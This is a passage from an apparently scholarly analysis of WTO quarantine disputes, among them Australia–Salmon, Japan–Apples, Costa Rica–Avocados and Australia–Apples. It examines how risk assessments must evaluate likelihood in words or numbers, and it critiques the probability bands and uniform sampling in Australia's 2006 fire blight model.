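Other passages in the Final Report were vaguer. The report referred to "an unknown chance" that imported fish would be infected. It described the chance that scraps would reach Australian fish as probably small, but added that "because of the potential consequences this chance cannot be ignored". That remark may be sensible policy, but it doesn't estimate how small the chance is. The Panel found that such passages sometimes amounted to "general and vague statements of mere possibility", and the Appellate Body relied on this finding when it held that the Final Report did not meet the second requirement.

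In paragraph 124 the Appellate Body said that assessors may express likelihood in numbers or in words. Let *p* be the chance that a year's imports will cause an outbreak. An outbreak is possible if *p* is greater than zero. Evaluating its likelihood means describing how large *p* is, whether with a figure ("about one in a hundred"), a ceiling ("no more than one in ten") or a word with reasons behind it ("very low, because the parasite needs a host that Australia lacks"). The Appellate Body required such an evaluation, but paragraph 124 sets no minimum threshold, meaning a fixed value that *p* must exceed before a government may act.

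### What the Panel's scientists missed in the Final Report

Four experts advised the Panel, first in writing and then at a meeting with the Panel and the parties in Geneva on 4 February 1998, recorded in the WTO's *Transcript of the Joint Meeting with Experts* (1998). Dr Winton, who sat on the OIE's Fish Diseases Commission, largely stayed out of the argument about Australia's reports. The other three disagreed about what a risk assessment needs, but none of them thought the Final Report was adequate.

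Dr Burmaster, an American risk assessor, believed that an assessment for a dispute like this one should use probability distributions, which show both how much a quantity varies and how uncertain our knowledge of it is. On this view, the 1995 draft and the Final Report were equally inadequate because neither was quantitative.

Dr Rodgers did not insist on numbers. He thought the 1995 draft was an acceptable qualitative assessment, and he agreed with its recommendation. He told the meeting that he "got completely lost" in the Final Report looking for sections that seemed out of place. He said it went through the diseases one by one without assigning the probabilities needed to reach a conclusion. It gave more weight to what was not known, and he thought the scientific advice had been considered and a political decision then reached after the public consultation.

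Dr Wooldridge, who was helping to rewrite the OIE's guidelines, gave the fullest account of what was missing. In her view, an assessor has to set out the path from the infected fish to the outbreak, gather information on the probability of each step, and then judge the probability of the whole path, in figures or in words such as "negligible". Showing that a path exists is not enough, because anyone who knows of a disease can always think of some way for it to spread.

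She also explained how the Final Report had gone wrong. It concluded that it lacked the data to calculate a probability, and then proceeded as if it could discuss only whether infection was possible. The 1995 draft had shown that a report could instead say in words how probable infection was, and why. She was scathing about the sentence on "an unknown chance", remarking that "we can work this out before we undertake a risk assessment". She admitted that she was not a fish expert and could not judge whether the data in either report were accurate.

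The experts' evidence counts against the idea that the Final Report contained no evaluation. Dr Rodgers thought that the Final Report, the 1995 draft and a risk assessment that Canada had commissioned in 1997 all reached a similar scientific conclusion, that the risk was low or negligible. But the Final Report called the risk low only "if suitable risk management interventions are made". That is a judgement about the risk after Australia has taken precautions, so a reader needs to know which precautions.

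### Five options and no comparison

This is the subject of the third requirement, and Australia failed it as a separate matter. The authors of the Final Report had rejected two options at the outset, which were to lift all restrictions and to ban every salmon product. They then listed five others:

- admit salmon that has been through heat treatment, either before export or on arrival
- follow the recommendations of a scientific working party on aquatic quarantine
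- admit fillets that are ready for sale
- admit headless, gutted salmon without gills, as the 1995 draft had recommended
- admit any gutted salmon, which was all that the OIE asked for

For individual diseases, the 1996 Final Report discussed how far steps such as testing, freezing or restricting where the fish came from might help. But according to the WTO Panel, it did not substantially evaluate how much each of the five options would reduce the overall risk. The Panel was willing to assume that the report's discussion was sufficient, but the Appellate Body held that it was not.

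The missing comparison mattered because Australia's stated goal was to reduce the risk to "very low levels", not to zero. If ready-to-sell fillets would achieve that, the goal did not require a ban on uncooked salmon. Dr Wooldridge told the Panel that a country that wants to refuse imports altogether should assess the risk with the strictest practicable safeguards in place and show that it is still unacceptable. Australia had not done this. The Final Report did not substantively assess even heat treatment, the option closest to the policy that Australia kept. It noted that for many of the diseases there were no data on how much heat the organisms could withstand.

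### Unknowns and zero risk

Australia's strongest excuse was that scientists knew little about disease in wild fish, and less about how Australian species would respond to foreign infections. The WTO Appellate Body replied that "unknown and uncertain elements" do not justify departing from the requirements for a risk assessment. The only exception is Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures.

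The Panel had said that no assessment could be "premised on the concept of 'zero risk'". It reasoned that almost any import carries some remote possibility of harm, so if that were enough, every ban would count as having a risk assessment behind it. The European Communities found this perplexing and worried that readers would take it to mean that a government may not aim for zero risk. The Appellate Body said that a government may aim for zero risk, as long as there is an ascertainable risk and somebody has evaluated it.

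Australia also lost on a separate ground, Article 5.5, which requires a government to treat comparable risks alike, whatever level of risk it chooses. Australia admitted frozen herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, both of which the Panel presumed to be at least as dangerous as the salmon it kept out. *The Weakest Link* (Atik 2004) examines this part of the ruling.

### Does the dictionary carry the argument?

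Defining "likelihood" as "probability" only replaces one word with a synonym. It leaves open whether the Appellate Body meant a degree of likelihood or something judged likely. Only paragraph 124 settles this, because it sets no minimum threshold, which fits only the first meaning.

The OIE's documents are better evidence because they were written for this kind of work, though they do not quite fit the ruling either. The guidelines describe assessors using point estimates or probability distributions, which supports Dr Burmaster's demand for figures more than the Appellate Body's acceptance of likelihood expressed in words. But the OIE also says that no single method suits every case, and the treaty only requires countries to take the OIE's techniques into account.

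The best argument for reading "likelihood" as more than possibility comes from the rest of the treaty's sentence, which requires assessors to evaluate likelihood "according to" the measures that the country might apply. Whole salmon, gutted salmon, fillets and perhaps even badly heated salmon could all cause an outbreak. If assessors only had to say whether an outbreak was possible, they would write "possible" beside every option, and the government would learn nothing from comparing them. Assessors therefore need degrees of likelihood. The definition for food risks has no such clause, which helps explain why the drafters might have used a weaker word there.

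### Does the rule penalise caution?

The test in Australia–Salmon might seem to favour optimistic officials over pessimistic ones. When both look at the same patchy evidence, the optimists conclude that the risk is negligible and pass, while the pessimists worry about what the evidence doesn't contain, recommend caution and fail.

However, the Appellate Body objected to how the Final Report handled the unknowns, not to its caution. Suppose, in the four-step example, that scientists have no idea how often an exposure starts a lasting outbreak, and that the other three steps multiply to one in a million. With a million fish a year, the worst case, in which every exposure starts an outbreak, is about one outbreak a year, and the true figure may be far lower. A cautious government can act on the worst case. Dr Rodgers thought that assessors could use worst-case scenarios where they lacked reliable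 data.

Risks can also be compared despite the gap. If selling only fillets means that a tenth as many scraps reach the water, it cuts the risk tenfold, whatever the unknown number is. Similarly, under the OIE's guidelines, a large enough reduction may make an accurate estimate of the original risk unnecessary.

Australia had no less evidence in 1996 than in 1995. The Panel found the new approach "surprising", given that Australia already had a draft that evaluated probability. New Zealand had also assessed the same Canadian fish in 1994, for 23 diseases, and judged 15 of them to be negligible risks simply because infected fish were so unlikely to arrive. Dr Wooldridge said this part of the work should apply equally to Australia, as the salmon left Canada in the same condition wherever it was going. Dr Rodgers thought a similar study in Australia might not reach the same conclusions, because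 Australia has different waters and native fish. But this would be a reason for Australia to do such a study. Australia produced a new assessment in 1999, and Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, treats the follow-up dispute as evidence that the SPS Agreement can protect health effectively.

The objection is stronger for a hazard where nobody can estimate any of the steps, even roughly. The honest answer is then "an unknown chance", which fails the test, and the government has to rely on Article 5.7, with its duty to look for more evidence. The test also creates a bad incentive, because an assessor who writes "low" on a hunch may look better than one who admits to not knowing, at least until the other side's experts ask where "low" came from. A reasoned range, such as "somewhere between negligible and moderate, depending on whether native fish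 are susceptible", ought to count as an evaluation, since it gives the government some idea of the likelihood and of what would settle the matter. The Appellate Body did not address this.

### Gruszczynski's criticism

*Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* contains the fullest criticism of the likelihood requirement. Gruszczynski first argues that the ruling contradicts itself. The Appellate Body had said in EC–Hormones that assessors need not show a minimum level of risk, and he thinks this made sense because that case was about mere "potential". But he argues that likelihood has a quantitative dimension, and he questions how assessors can establish it without demonstrating a minimum magnitude of risk.

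A rule can require a risk assessment to state how likely an outbreak is without requiring that likelihood to reach a minimum. "One in ten million" fully answers the question of how likely an outbreak is, and so does "negligible, because the organism dies when frozen". Gruszczynski conflates the requirement to state a likelihood with a requirement that it reach a minimum.

His second complaint is that an assessment in words can address only the possibility of a causal link, not its likelihood. If he is right, a country may not act against a quarantine risk that nobody can quantify, whatever level of protection it has chosen. Dr Rodgers gave him some support, writing to the Panel that a subjective, qualitative analysis cannot generate the same probability as a quantitative one. But the Appellate Body set a lower standard than "the same probability". The 1995 draft contained no calculated probability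 of an outbreak, and both Dr Rodgers and Dr Wooldridge accepted it as a proper assessment. The Appellate Body also said that assessors may use words, which would be pointless if words could never express likelihood.

Gruszczynski suggests ignoring the difference between "potential" and "likelihood" and applying the weaker standard to both kinds of risk. This would remove the oddity that a cattle disease has to meet a stricter test than a chemical in beef. But it would make the third requirement nearly useless, for the reason given above, and would let a country ban fish just because somebody had thought of a way they might spread disease. The treaty can fairly be criticised for this oddity, but it is up to governments, not adjudicators, to remove it by amending the text.

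A more serious weakness seems to be that the Appellate Body accepted likelihood expressed in words but did not explain which words are enough, or how much reasoning must support them. At the meeting in Geneva, Dr Rodgers read out phrases that the assessments had used, including "negligible", "extremely unlikely", "acceptably low" and "exceedingly small", and wondered whether his colleagues could tell him how the phrases differed.

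## How can likelihood be evaluated without numbers?

Neither the treaty nor the Appellate Body's 1998 report explains how "extremely unlikely" differs from "exceedingly small", so panels have since had to decide which verbal assessments are good enough. Two of the most useful cases concern quarantine risks that were assessed in words in 1999, by Australia for dead salmon and by Japan for fresh apples. Australia's assessment survived Canada's challenge, while Japan's failed on both points the United States raised against it.

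### Australia's second attempt

A WTO arbitrator gave Australia until July 1999 to bring its salmon rules into line with the 1998 ruling. The quarantine service, AQIS, began a new study, which Kahn, Beers and colleagues wrote up as *Import Risk Analysis on Non-viable Salmonids and Non-salmonid Marine Finfish* (1999). ("Non-viable" means dead, and salmonids include salmon and trout.) On 19 July Australia ended its 24-year ban on uncooked salmon and announced conditions for importing it. Canada thought these were still too strict and went back to the same Panel, which issued a second report in February 2000.

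According to Taylor's account of that report, the Australian assessors judged in words how likely each disease was to enter the country in gutted salmon and establish itself there. They also judged how severe the effects would be, and compared the two judgements with the level of risk that Australia was prepared to accept. A disease that was unlikely to establish itself and would do little damage needed no special precautions, but an equally unlikely one that could do great damage might need them. For each disease, the assessors then discussed how much each of several possible precautions would change the likelihood and the consequences.

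Two imaginary diseases show how an assessor can grade likelihood in words. The first is a parasite that lives in the gut of salmon and can breed only inside a certain worm. Gutting removes nearly all the parasites, and Australia does not have the worm, so the assessor can call the likelihood "negligible" and end the assessment. The second is a virus that collects in the gills, survives freezing and infects trout. Few ocean-caught salmon carry it, so the assessor grades the likelihood as "low" for whole fish and "very low" for fish without heads and gills, because much less of the virus remains. If the virus could wipe out trout farms, a government that accepts only a very low risk of such a disaster will admit headless fish and refuse whole ones. Neither assessment uses numbers, but both give specific reasons that a fish pathologist can dispute.

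Canada did not dispute that the assessors had identified the diseases properly, but it disputed their evaluation of likelihood and their comparison of precautions, and lost on both. The Panel contrasted the new analysis with Australia's 1996 report, which had evaluated only whether disease could enter. It also found the new evaluation objective and supported by enough scientific evidence.

Scientists probably learned little about disease in wild salmon between December 1996 and July 1999, so the improvement presumably came mostly from the method. AQIS's *Salmon Risk Analysis Concordance*, a list of late changes to the text, mentions a new paragraph on the absence of definitive data and another on how AQIS takes quantitative analyses into account. In 1996 the assessors stopped evaluating likelihood because data were missing. In 1999 they evaluated it anyway and treated the missing data as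 something to explain.

The verbal grades also helped Australia answer the charge of arbitrary distinctions, on which it had lost in 1998. Canada objected that Australia now admitted whole pilchards on easier terms than salmon. The Panel replied that only one of the major salmon diseases was associated with pilchards, and that there was no evidence of pilchards passing it to salmon or trout. The 1999 analysis thus gave Australia the kind of reason a government needs for treating two products differently.

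Taylor argues that the outcome proves critics wrong to call the scientific burden insurmountable. He is right that a government could meet it, and this was the first time the WTO had largely upheld a health measure. But he also cites the ruling as evidence that the SPS Agreement can protect human health, although the salmon dispute was about the health of fish. The result was also partly due to the extent of Australia's concessions, since the Panel was no longer reviewing a ban.

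### Fillets under 450 grams

Among Australia's new rules for salmon from Canada, the Panel rejected one. Quarantine officers could release the fish only in "consumer-ready" form, which covered skinless fillets of any weight, but cutlets, fillets with skin and headless fish only if they weighed less than 450 grams. (The Panel separately faulted the state of Tasmania, which had its own restrictions on Canadian salmon.)

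Australia said that the rule would keep imported salmon out of commercial processing plants, whose waste might spread disease. This was a real concern, and the 1996 report had mentioned factories that discharge untreated waste. But the 1999 analysis did not explain why the rule was necessary. It found that removing the head and gills and washing the fish thoroughly reduced the risk significantly, and the three scientists who advised the Panel found no justification in it for going further. The Panel therefore saw no rational relationship between the analysis and the rule.

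Australia might have answered that reducing a risk "significantly" does not mean reducing it enough, since a precaution can cut a risk by 90% and still leave more than a cautious government will accept. To support that argument, someone would have had to assess how much risk remained after washing and how much of it the weight limit would remove, as the assessors had done for the other precautions.

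The Panel also thought Australia could discourage processing in a less restrictive way, by requiring exporters to pack each piece of salmon individually, which would make it unattractive to processors. New Zealand had similar requirements. Hotels, restaurants and large families wanted bigger pieces, so exporters lost a good deal of trade under the weight limit. The two governments settled the dispute in May 2000 and Australia gave up the consumer-ready rule, according to a letter to Canada's ambassador to the WTO that appears in *Dispute Settlement* (2000).

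### Apples, pears and grafting wood

Japan's case concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease of apples, pears, quinces, loquats and several garden plants. Infected fruit oozes bacteria, which wind, rain, insects and birds carry to open flowers. The disease was first reported in New York State in 1793 and has since reached New Zealand, Britain, Egypt and much of Europe. Japan said it was free of fire blight, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of the dispute.

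Japan admitted American apples only under strict controls. Inspectors had to visit each export orchard at least three times a year, when the trees blossomed, when the fruit was small and at harvest. If they found fire blight within 500 metres of an orchard, Japan refused its apples, even if the orchard itself was healthy. The United States complained to the WTO in 2002. In *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003), a Panel ruled against Japan in July, and the Appellate Body upheld the Panel's main findings in November.

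Both governments treated a pest risk analysis from 1999 as the assessment behind the controls. The analysis covered various plants that can carry fire blight, including apples, and reached one conclusion about all of them together. But the evidence from both sides showed that the risk varies considerably from one plant to another. In some cases the disease has spread through nursery plants and budding material, the shoots that growers graft onto other trees. A combined conclusion about grafting wood and eating apples may be correct without establishing anything about the risk from the apples.

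Japan replied that assessors may choose their own method, and that it had organised its study around the disease instead of the product. The WTO Appellate Body agreed that governments have this choice, but required assessors to give each possible carrier its own likelihood however they organise the study. This applied to quarantine the same requirement of specificity that the European Communities' general studies of hormones and cancer had failed to meet.

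Some parts of the 1999 analysis dealt with apples, but the Panel found that they noted the possibility of fire blight entering with the fruit without evaluating how probable it was. The Panel's scientific advisers identified several steps on the route that the analysis had overlooked. The Panel granted that the analysis contained "some" evaluation, which the Appellate Body had already held to be insufficient in the salmon case, and called it considerably less substantial than Australia's failed 1996 report.

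The authors had also considered only the controls that Japan already had. They assumed that all of these would apply together and did not assess what each contributed. Suppose that each of three independent controls stops 99 infected apples out of 100. Any two of them let through one in 10,000, and all three let through one in a million. A government may still want the third control, but its assessors should first tell it what the other two achieve. Two of the scientific advisers, Dr Hale and Dr Smith, thought that the authors had prejudged the outcome and mainly wanted to show that every existing control was of some use. The Appellate Body said that an assessment should not be carried out to justify decisions after the fact.

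### Following one apple

Under Article 2.2, the Panel also had to decide whether there was sufficient scientific evidence for Japan's controls. It did so by following the route that an American apple would have to take to start an outbreak:

1. **The apple carries the bacteria.** Ripe apples without symptoms are unlikely to be infected. Bacteria on their skin are very rare, and the evidence did not support the idea that bacteria live inside them. Unripe apples can be infected, but they would reach Japan only through a handling error or an illegal act.
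2. **The bacteria survive the journey.** In an infected apple they can survive handling, storage and transport. They are not likely to survive on the crates.
3. **The bacteria reach a host plant in Japan.** This would take a further sequence of events, which the Panel considered unlikely and which nobody had demonstrated in an experiment.

The Panel concluded, without using figures, that the risk was negligible. Its findings are roughly the kind of evaluation that Japan's assessors should have produced, whatever answer they reached. The second step mostly favours Japan, so the findings do not all point to a low risk. A reader can see that the conclusion depends on the first and third steps, and that an experiment in which discarded apples infected nearby blossom would undermine it.

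The Panel then found the controls "clearly disproportionate" to the risk, and therefore found no rational relationship between the controls and the evidence. The Appellate Body saw no error in that. There are two reasons not to read this finding as setting a minimum size of risk. First, the Appellate Body said that this comparison suited the circumstances of the case, and that other methods might suit others. Second, nobody had shown that the last step could happen at all, so the risk was close to theoretical uncertainty. If experiments had shown that it happened once in a million times, a government that accepted no outbreaks would have had a better argument for strict controls.

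Japan complained that the Panel had followed the scientists advising it instead of giving weight to Japan's more cautious reading of the evidence. Fire blight had repeatedly crossed oceans, and several efforts to find out how had failed. The WTO Appellate Body answered that a panel must assess the facts objectively and need not favour the importing country's approach.

Japan's point about history deserved a fuller answer. The record shows that something carries fire blight across oceans, which is evidence of a real danger. But it covers every carrier, including nursery plants, so it is weak evidence about apples until somebody estimates their share. An assessor could have looked at how many apples went from infected countries to disease-free ones and whether outbreaks followed, much as Australia's 1995 draft had done for salmon. Under the 2008 hormones ruling, a panel would now have to start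 from the scientific basis Japan relied on. With that starting point, a panel might have considered Japan's argument more patiently, but the evaluation would still have been missing.

### Must the exporter disprove every route?

Japan also argued that the United States had not proved enough, because it had dealt only with ripe, symptomless apples. Japan feared that infected apples would be let through by mistake. In its view, the complaining country had to show that the evidence was insufficient for "any" of the risks behind the controls, which would have included risks from unlikely or purely theoretical routes.

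In paragraph 159 of its report, the WTO Appellate Body found no basis for this approach. It gave three reasons why evidence about ripe apples was enough to make a prima facie case:

- The United States had complained only about the treatment of ripe, symptomless apples, and a complainant does not have to prove a claim that it does not make.
- These were the apples that it normally exported, and the scientific advisers had described handling errors and illegal acts as "small" or "debatable" risks.
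- Nothing in the record suggested that any other apples had ever reached Japan from the United States.

Japan could still raise the danger of infected apples in its defence, although the United States had wanted the Panel to ignore it. A government may take human error into account, just as it could take account of farmers who misuse hormones, and one adviser had pointed out that plant inspections are rarely fully efficient. But whoever asserts a fact has to prove it. Japan's only evidence about American export controls was a case in November 2002, when codling moth larvae turned up in apples shipped from Washington State to Taiwan. This shows that inspectors miss things, but the case did not involve fire blight.

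If Japan had won this point, the distinction between assessed and imagined risks would have had almost no practical effect. An importing country could have listed every conceivable route without evaluating any of them, and the exporter would have had to prove that none ever occurs.

The rule also makes things harder for importers. The exporter usually knows far more about its own orchards and packing sheds, so an importer worried about sorting errors has to find evidence about the exporter's inspectors. The European Communities had a similar problem when the United States and Canada withheld their data on one of the hormones. In Japan–Apples this probably mattered little, because the Panel thought the last step was unlikely even for an infected apple.

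### Insufficient evidence and uncertain evidence

As a fallback, Japan invoked Article 5.7, the exception that allows provisional measures when evidence is insufficient. The Panel held that there was plenty of evidence, because scientists had studied fire blight for about 200 years.

Japan responded that Article 5.7 should cover two kinds of uncertainty. "New uncertainty" arises when somebody identifies a new risk. "Unresolved uncertainty" remains when scientists have done a lot of research without settling the question, and Japan argued that fire blight in apples was such a case.

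The WTO Appellate Body rejected this in paragraphs 179 to 185. It held that evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk "in quantitative or qualitative terms". Scientific uncertainty is different and does not trigger the exception. However, evidence can be insufficient even after a large amount of research, if that research has produced no reliable results. The test is whether assessors can use the evidence to evaluate likelihood, and for fire blight in apples they could.

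The words "or qualitative" narrow the exception. If every assessment had to contain figures, a government could often say that the figures did not exist and act provisionally. Because an assessment can be in words, evidence that supports only a conclusion such as "low, because few ocean-caught fish carry the disease" is sufficient, and a government cannot cite a lack of figures as a reason not to write one.

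In practice, the difference between uncertain and insufficient evidence is one of degree. Suppose three assessors each study a different pest. The first concludes that an outbreak is very unlikely, with some doubt about one step. The second can say only that the likelihood is between very low and moderate. The third says it could be anything from negligible to near certain, because nobody has studied how the pest spreads. The first plainly has sufficient evidence and the third does not. The second is harder to classify, but the range still excludes some likelihoods, so it would probably count as an assessment if there were reasons for both ends of the range.

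Evidence that was once sufficient can also become insufficient. In US–Continued Suspension, the later hormones case, the Panel said this requires a "critical mass" of new findings. The WTO Appellate Body considered that test too inflexible. New studies may cast enough doubt on an old assessment to justify caution, even if they do not overturn it.

### The steps that international standards list

For plant risks, the international methods that assessors must take into account come from the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty body under the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Its standard on quarantine pests, ISPM 11, dates from 2001, with later revisions. Assessors who follow it consider how likely it is that:

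- the pest is present in the goods where they come from
- it survives transport and storage
- it survives the existing controls
- it gets from the goods to a suitable host
- it then establishes itself and spreads

The version that the WTO Appellate Body quoted in Japan–Apples also includes the intended use of the goods and whether they go to few or many places. These factors can matter as much as the biology, because the same apple is more dangerous at a roadside stall next to an orchard than in a city office.

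The equivalent for animal diseases is the code of the World Organisation for Animal Health (formerly the OIE), which divides a risk assessment into four parts. The entry assessment covers how the disease could arrive, the exposure assessment covers how local animals or people could come into contact with it, and the consequence assessment covers the resulting harm. The final risk estimation combines these three.

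Both standards accept qualitative assessments, but neither fixes a scale of words, so assessors who want to use "low" and "very low" have to define them. They can tie a word to a frequency, such as once in ten years, but that turns it into a number. They can describe what would have to go wrong, so that "very low" means that several independent safeguards would have to fail together. Or they can compare the risk with a better-known one, which ISPM 11 allows. Japan's assessors might have written that apples were much less likely to bring in fire blight than grafting wood was, and explained why. This would have been useful even if nobody could put a figure on either likelihood.

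Likelihoods expressed in words are hard to combine. A route cannot be more likely than its least likely step, so an assessor who grades one step "very low" should not grade the whole route "low". But a route with five "low" steps is much less likely than a route with only one, and there is no obvious word for how much less. An assessor who gives such a route the grade of its least likely step will overstate the risk. A cautious government may accept this if it knows about the overstatement.

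The more dangerous mistake is to leave out the quantity of goods. The one-in-100-million chance per fish in the salmon example is extremely low, but importing a hundred million fish a year would mean about one outbreak a year. An assessor who calls a risk "extremely low" therefore has to say whether this means per fish, per shipment or per year. Otherwise two experts can agree on every fact and still describe the risk differently.

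### Avocados and weak evidence

Costa Rica–Avocados is the most recent quarantine ruling that deals at length with a qualitative assessment. Mexico complained in 2017 about Costa Rica's restrictions on fresh Mexican avocados, and the Panel reported in April 2022. The dispute concerned avocado sunblotch viroid, which damages avocado trees and is simpler than a virus, according to the Panel report in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2022*. Because the imported avocados were for eating, the viroid could infect an orchard only if it got from a kitchen to a tree, for instance because somebody planted the stone. Costa Rica had to show how likely this was, as well as how common the viroid was in Mexican fruit.

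Costa Rica's plant-health service wrote two risk analyses, dated July 2017, and had a manual setting out its qualitative method. Mexico challenged the manual, the analyses and the import rules, according to Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia. Shields (2022) reported for Reuters, in *WTO panel largely backs Mexico in row with Costa Rica over avocados*, that the Panel found the assessment lacked a sufficient scientific basis but dismissed or did not examine some of Mexico's other claims.

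According to a Japanese-language study published by RIETI, an economic research institute in Tokyo, the Panel reached its conclusion by applying the approach of the 2008 hormones ruling. It examined the scientific basis of the assessment separately from the assessors' reasoning from it. The Panel limited a government's freedom to choose its sources, which some scholars had considered wide because a government may rely on minority science. It looked closely at several of the sources that Costa Rica's assessors had used and decided that they did not count as legitimate science.

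Japan's assessment failed in 1999 because its assessors skipped steps, but a grade can also fail because the evidence for it is poor. Suppose an assessor rates it "highly likely" that people will plant avocado stones, based on a questionnaire sent to a few dozen gardeners. The assessor has included the step, given a clear grade and stated a reason that readers can check, but the evidence is weak because gardeners are more likely than most people to plant things. In a chain of verbal grades, one weak survey like this can decide the outcome, because there may be no other evidence at that step.

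In its conclusions, the Panel also faulted Costa Rica for leaving out economic factors that the treaty requires governments to consider when they assess plant risks. These were the potential loss of production or sales, the cost of controlling or eradicating the viroid, and the relative cost-effectiveness of other ways to limit the risk.

Mexico had requested consultations in March 2017, four months before the date on Costa Rica's two analyses. Costa Rica may have written them to defend restrictions it already had, as Japan's assessors seem to have done, although the reference number of one analysis suggests that work on it began in 2016. An analysis written during a dispute can still pass, as did the one Australia wrote in 1999 after losing.

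## Does putting numbers on a risk make the assessment sound?

Dr Burmaster, the American risk assessor who advised the salmon Panel in 1998, wanted any risk assessment in such a dispute to use probability distributions. Australia used them in its 2006 assessment of apples from New Zealand, but the assessment failed at the WTO because Australia could not justify many of the numbers in it.

Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921, two years after fire blight, the disease Japan feared from American apples, reached Auckland. It rejected requests to lift the ban in 1986, 1989 and 1995. New Zealand asked again in January 1999, and after three drafts and two Senate inquiries a government agency, Biosecurity Australia, published its final analysis in November 2006. The agency recommended admitting the apples on conditions, such as barring exports from any orchard with visible fire blight and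 requiring packing houses to disinfect the fruit. According to Schropp (2012), in *Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)*, the conditions were so strict and expensive that New Zealand would not agree to the procedures for meeting them, so in effect the ban continued.

New Zealand complained to the WTO, and in August 2010 a Panel ruled against Australia. Australia appealed over fire blight and the apple leafcurling midge, a fly whose larvae feed on apple leaves. The Appellate Body upheld the Panel's findings on the risk assessment in its November 2010 report, usually called Australia–Apples.

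### Eight steps and a simulation

The assessors asked what would happen if Australia imported New Zealand apples for a year without any precautions. They expected between 50 million and 400 million apples, most likely 150 million. For fire blight, they divided the journey from the orchard to Australia into eight steps and estimated a probability for each, usually as a range.

| Step | What the assessors estimated | Did the Panel find enough support for it? |
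|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bacteria are present in the orchard | No |
| 2 | An apple from such an orchard carries them | No |
| 3 | A clean apple picks them up during harvest or on the way to the packing house | No |
| 4 | They survive processing in the packing house | New Zealand did not show otherwise |
| 5 | A clean apple picks them up in the packing house | No |
| 6 | They survive packing, inspection and shipping | New Zealand did not show otherwise |
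| 7 | A clean apple picks them up during packing, inspection or shipping | Yes |
| 8 | They are still on the apple when it leaves Australian quarantine | No finding against it |

An apple can arrive with the bacteria because it carried them from the orchard, or because it left the orchard clean and picked them up in the packing house. The assessors calculated the probabilities of ten such scenarios and added them together to get 3.9%, or nearly six million infested apples a year.

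They then estimated how likely an apple was to end up near a plant that can catch fire blight, for 20 combinations of places, such as shops and packing houses, and plants, such as orchard trees and garden shrubs. Next they estimated "exposure", the chance that the bacteria would get from a discarded apple to one of these plants, and then how likely the disease was to establish itself and spread.

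A computer program combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value at random from each range, calculates the chance of an outbreak, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results. For fire blight, Schropp reports an annual chance between 0.0087 and 0.18, with a median of 0.044, or roughly one outbreak every 22 years.

### How "negligible" came to mean 75 times a year

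The assessors used a table to translate between numbers and words:

| Grade | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very likely to occur | 0.7 to 1 |
| Moderate | Would occur with an even probability | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Low | Unlikely to occur | 0.05 to 0.3 |
| Very low | Very unlikely to occur | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| Extremely low | Extremely unlikely to occur | One in a million to 0.001 |
| Negligible | Would almost certainly not occur | 0 to one in a million |

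An outbreak with an annual chance of 0.044 was therefore "very low" in likelihood. The assessors had no figures for the damage it would do, and graded the consequences in words as "high". Their rules for combining the two grades gave an overall risk of "low". Australia would accept a risk no higher than "very low", so it imposed conditions.

The assessors had given exposure the bottom band, zero to one in a million, for each apple in all 20 combinations. They also told the program to draw evenly from that band, so that it would pick any value in it as often as any other. The average draw is then one in two million. With 150 million apples a year:

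150,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 75

If an event that "would almost certainly not occur" could happen to any imported apple, the model would predict about 75 such events a year. It would predict 25 with imports of 50 million apples and 200 with 400 million.

The figure for exposure was lower because only infested apples can pass on fire blight. If each of nearly six million infested apples has a one in two million chance of passing it on, there would be about three transfers a year, before subtracting for apples that end up nowhere near a suitable plant. This is still a lot for something that almost certainly would not happen, and every later stage of the calculation depended on this figure.

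New Zealand calculated that if the band had stopped at one in 100 million, with nothing else changed, the simulation would have given an outbreak about every 2,220 years instead of every 22. An annual chance of one in 2,220 is below 0.001, so under the assessors' own rules the likelihood would have been "extremely low" and the risk "very low", which Australia accepted without precautions. Lowering the top of the band to one in 50 million would have been enough to reach the same rating. The case for the fire blight conditions therefore depended on the upper end of a band that the assessors had not justified.

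*Australian ban on New Zealand apples ruled WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2010) reports that the Panel found that this flaw and the even sampling magnified the risk, turning "the remotest of possibilities" into fairly frequent events. The Panel did not accept New Zealand's claim that 150 million apples was an exaggeration.

Australia reasonably argued that any link between a word and a range of numbers is arbitrary, and that its assessors did not have to use the bands in the table. It also said they had used the bottom band at only two points, and had treated all values in it as equally likely at only one. The WTO Appellate Body replied that when assessors convert numbers into words and back, the link between the two has to be objective, because an error in it distorts the final result.

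Where the bottom band is used in the calculation matters more than how often. Step 7 also used it, but this added at most 150 contaminated apples to nearly six million. Exposure multiplies the whole result, so a figure 50 times too high makes the chance of an outbreak roughly 50 times too high.

The assessors used the same table for the chance per apple and the chance of an outbreak per year, although "negligible" means very different things in the two cases. New Zealand complained that the table's bands came from a different context and that nobody had explained why they suited a fruit traded in such large numbers.

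Dr Deckers, one of the Panel's two fire blight specialists, told its meeting that a probability between zero and one in a million was "very low" and so "true". He was presumably thinking about a single apple, and it is easy to overlook how many apples would be imported.

### Even and triangular distributions

Drawing evenly from a range that starts at zero rarely produces values far below the top of the range, though it may look like the neutral choice when the answer is unknown. If a program draws evenly between zero and one in a million, 90% of the draws are above one in ten million and 99% are above one in 100 million. The assessors had in effect said they were 99% sure that the chance was more than one in 100 million, which they probably didn't mean.

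Dr Sgrillo, one of the Panel's two specialists in pest risk assessment, preferred a triangular distribution for such events. This distribution has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and the program draws more often near the most likely one. Its average is the sum of the three values divided by three. If the most likely value is practically zero, the average for this band is one in three million, which would give 50 events a year instead of 75.

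The triangular distribution would have helped only a little. It can lower the average for this band by at most a third, which would reduce the annual chance of an outbreak from 0.044 to about 0.03. The likelihood would still have been "very low", and Australia would still have imposed its conditions. The upper end of the band was a much more important error.

An even distribution is reasonable when the assessor has evidence for both ends of the range, has no reason to favour any value within it, and would get a similar answer from all of them. In one scenario, the assessors supposed that between 70% and 100% of the apples would go to packing houses at orchards. An even distribution can't do much harm there, because the top of the range is less than one and a half times the bottom. A range from zero to one in a million is different, because the event could happen anywhere from never to 150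 times a year.

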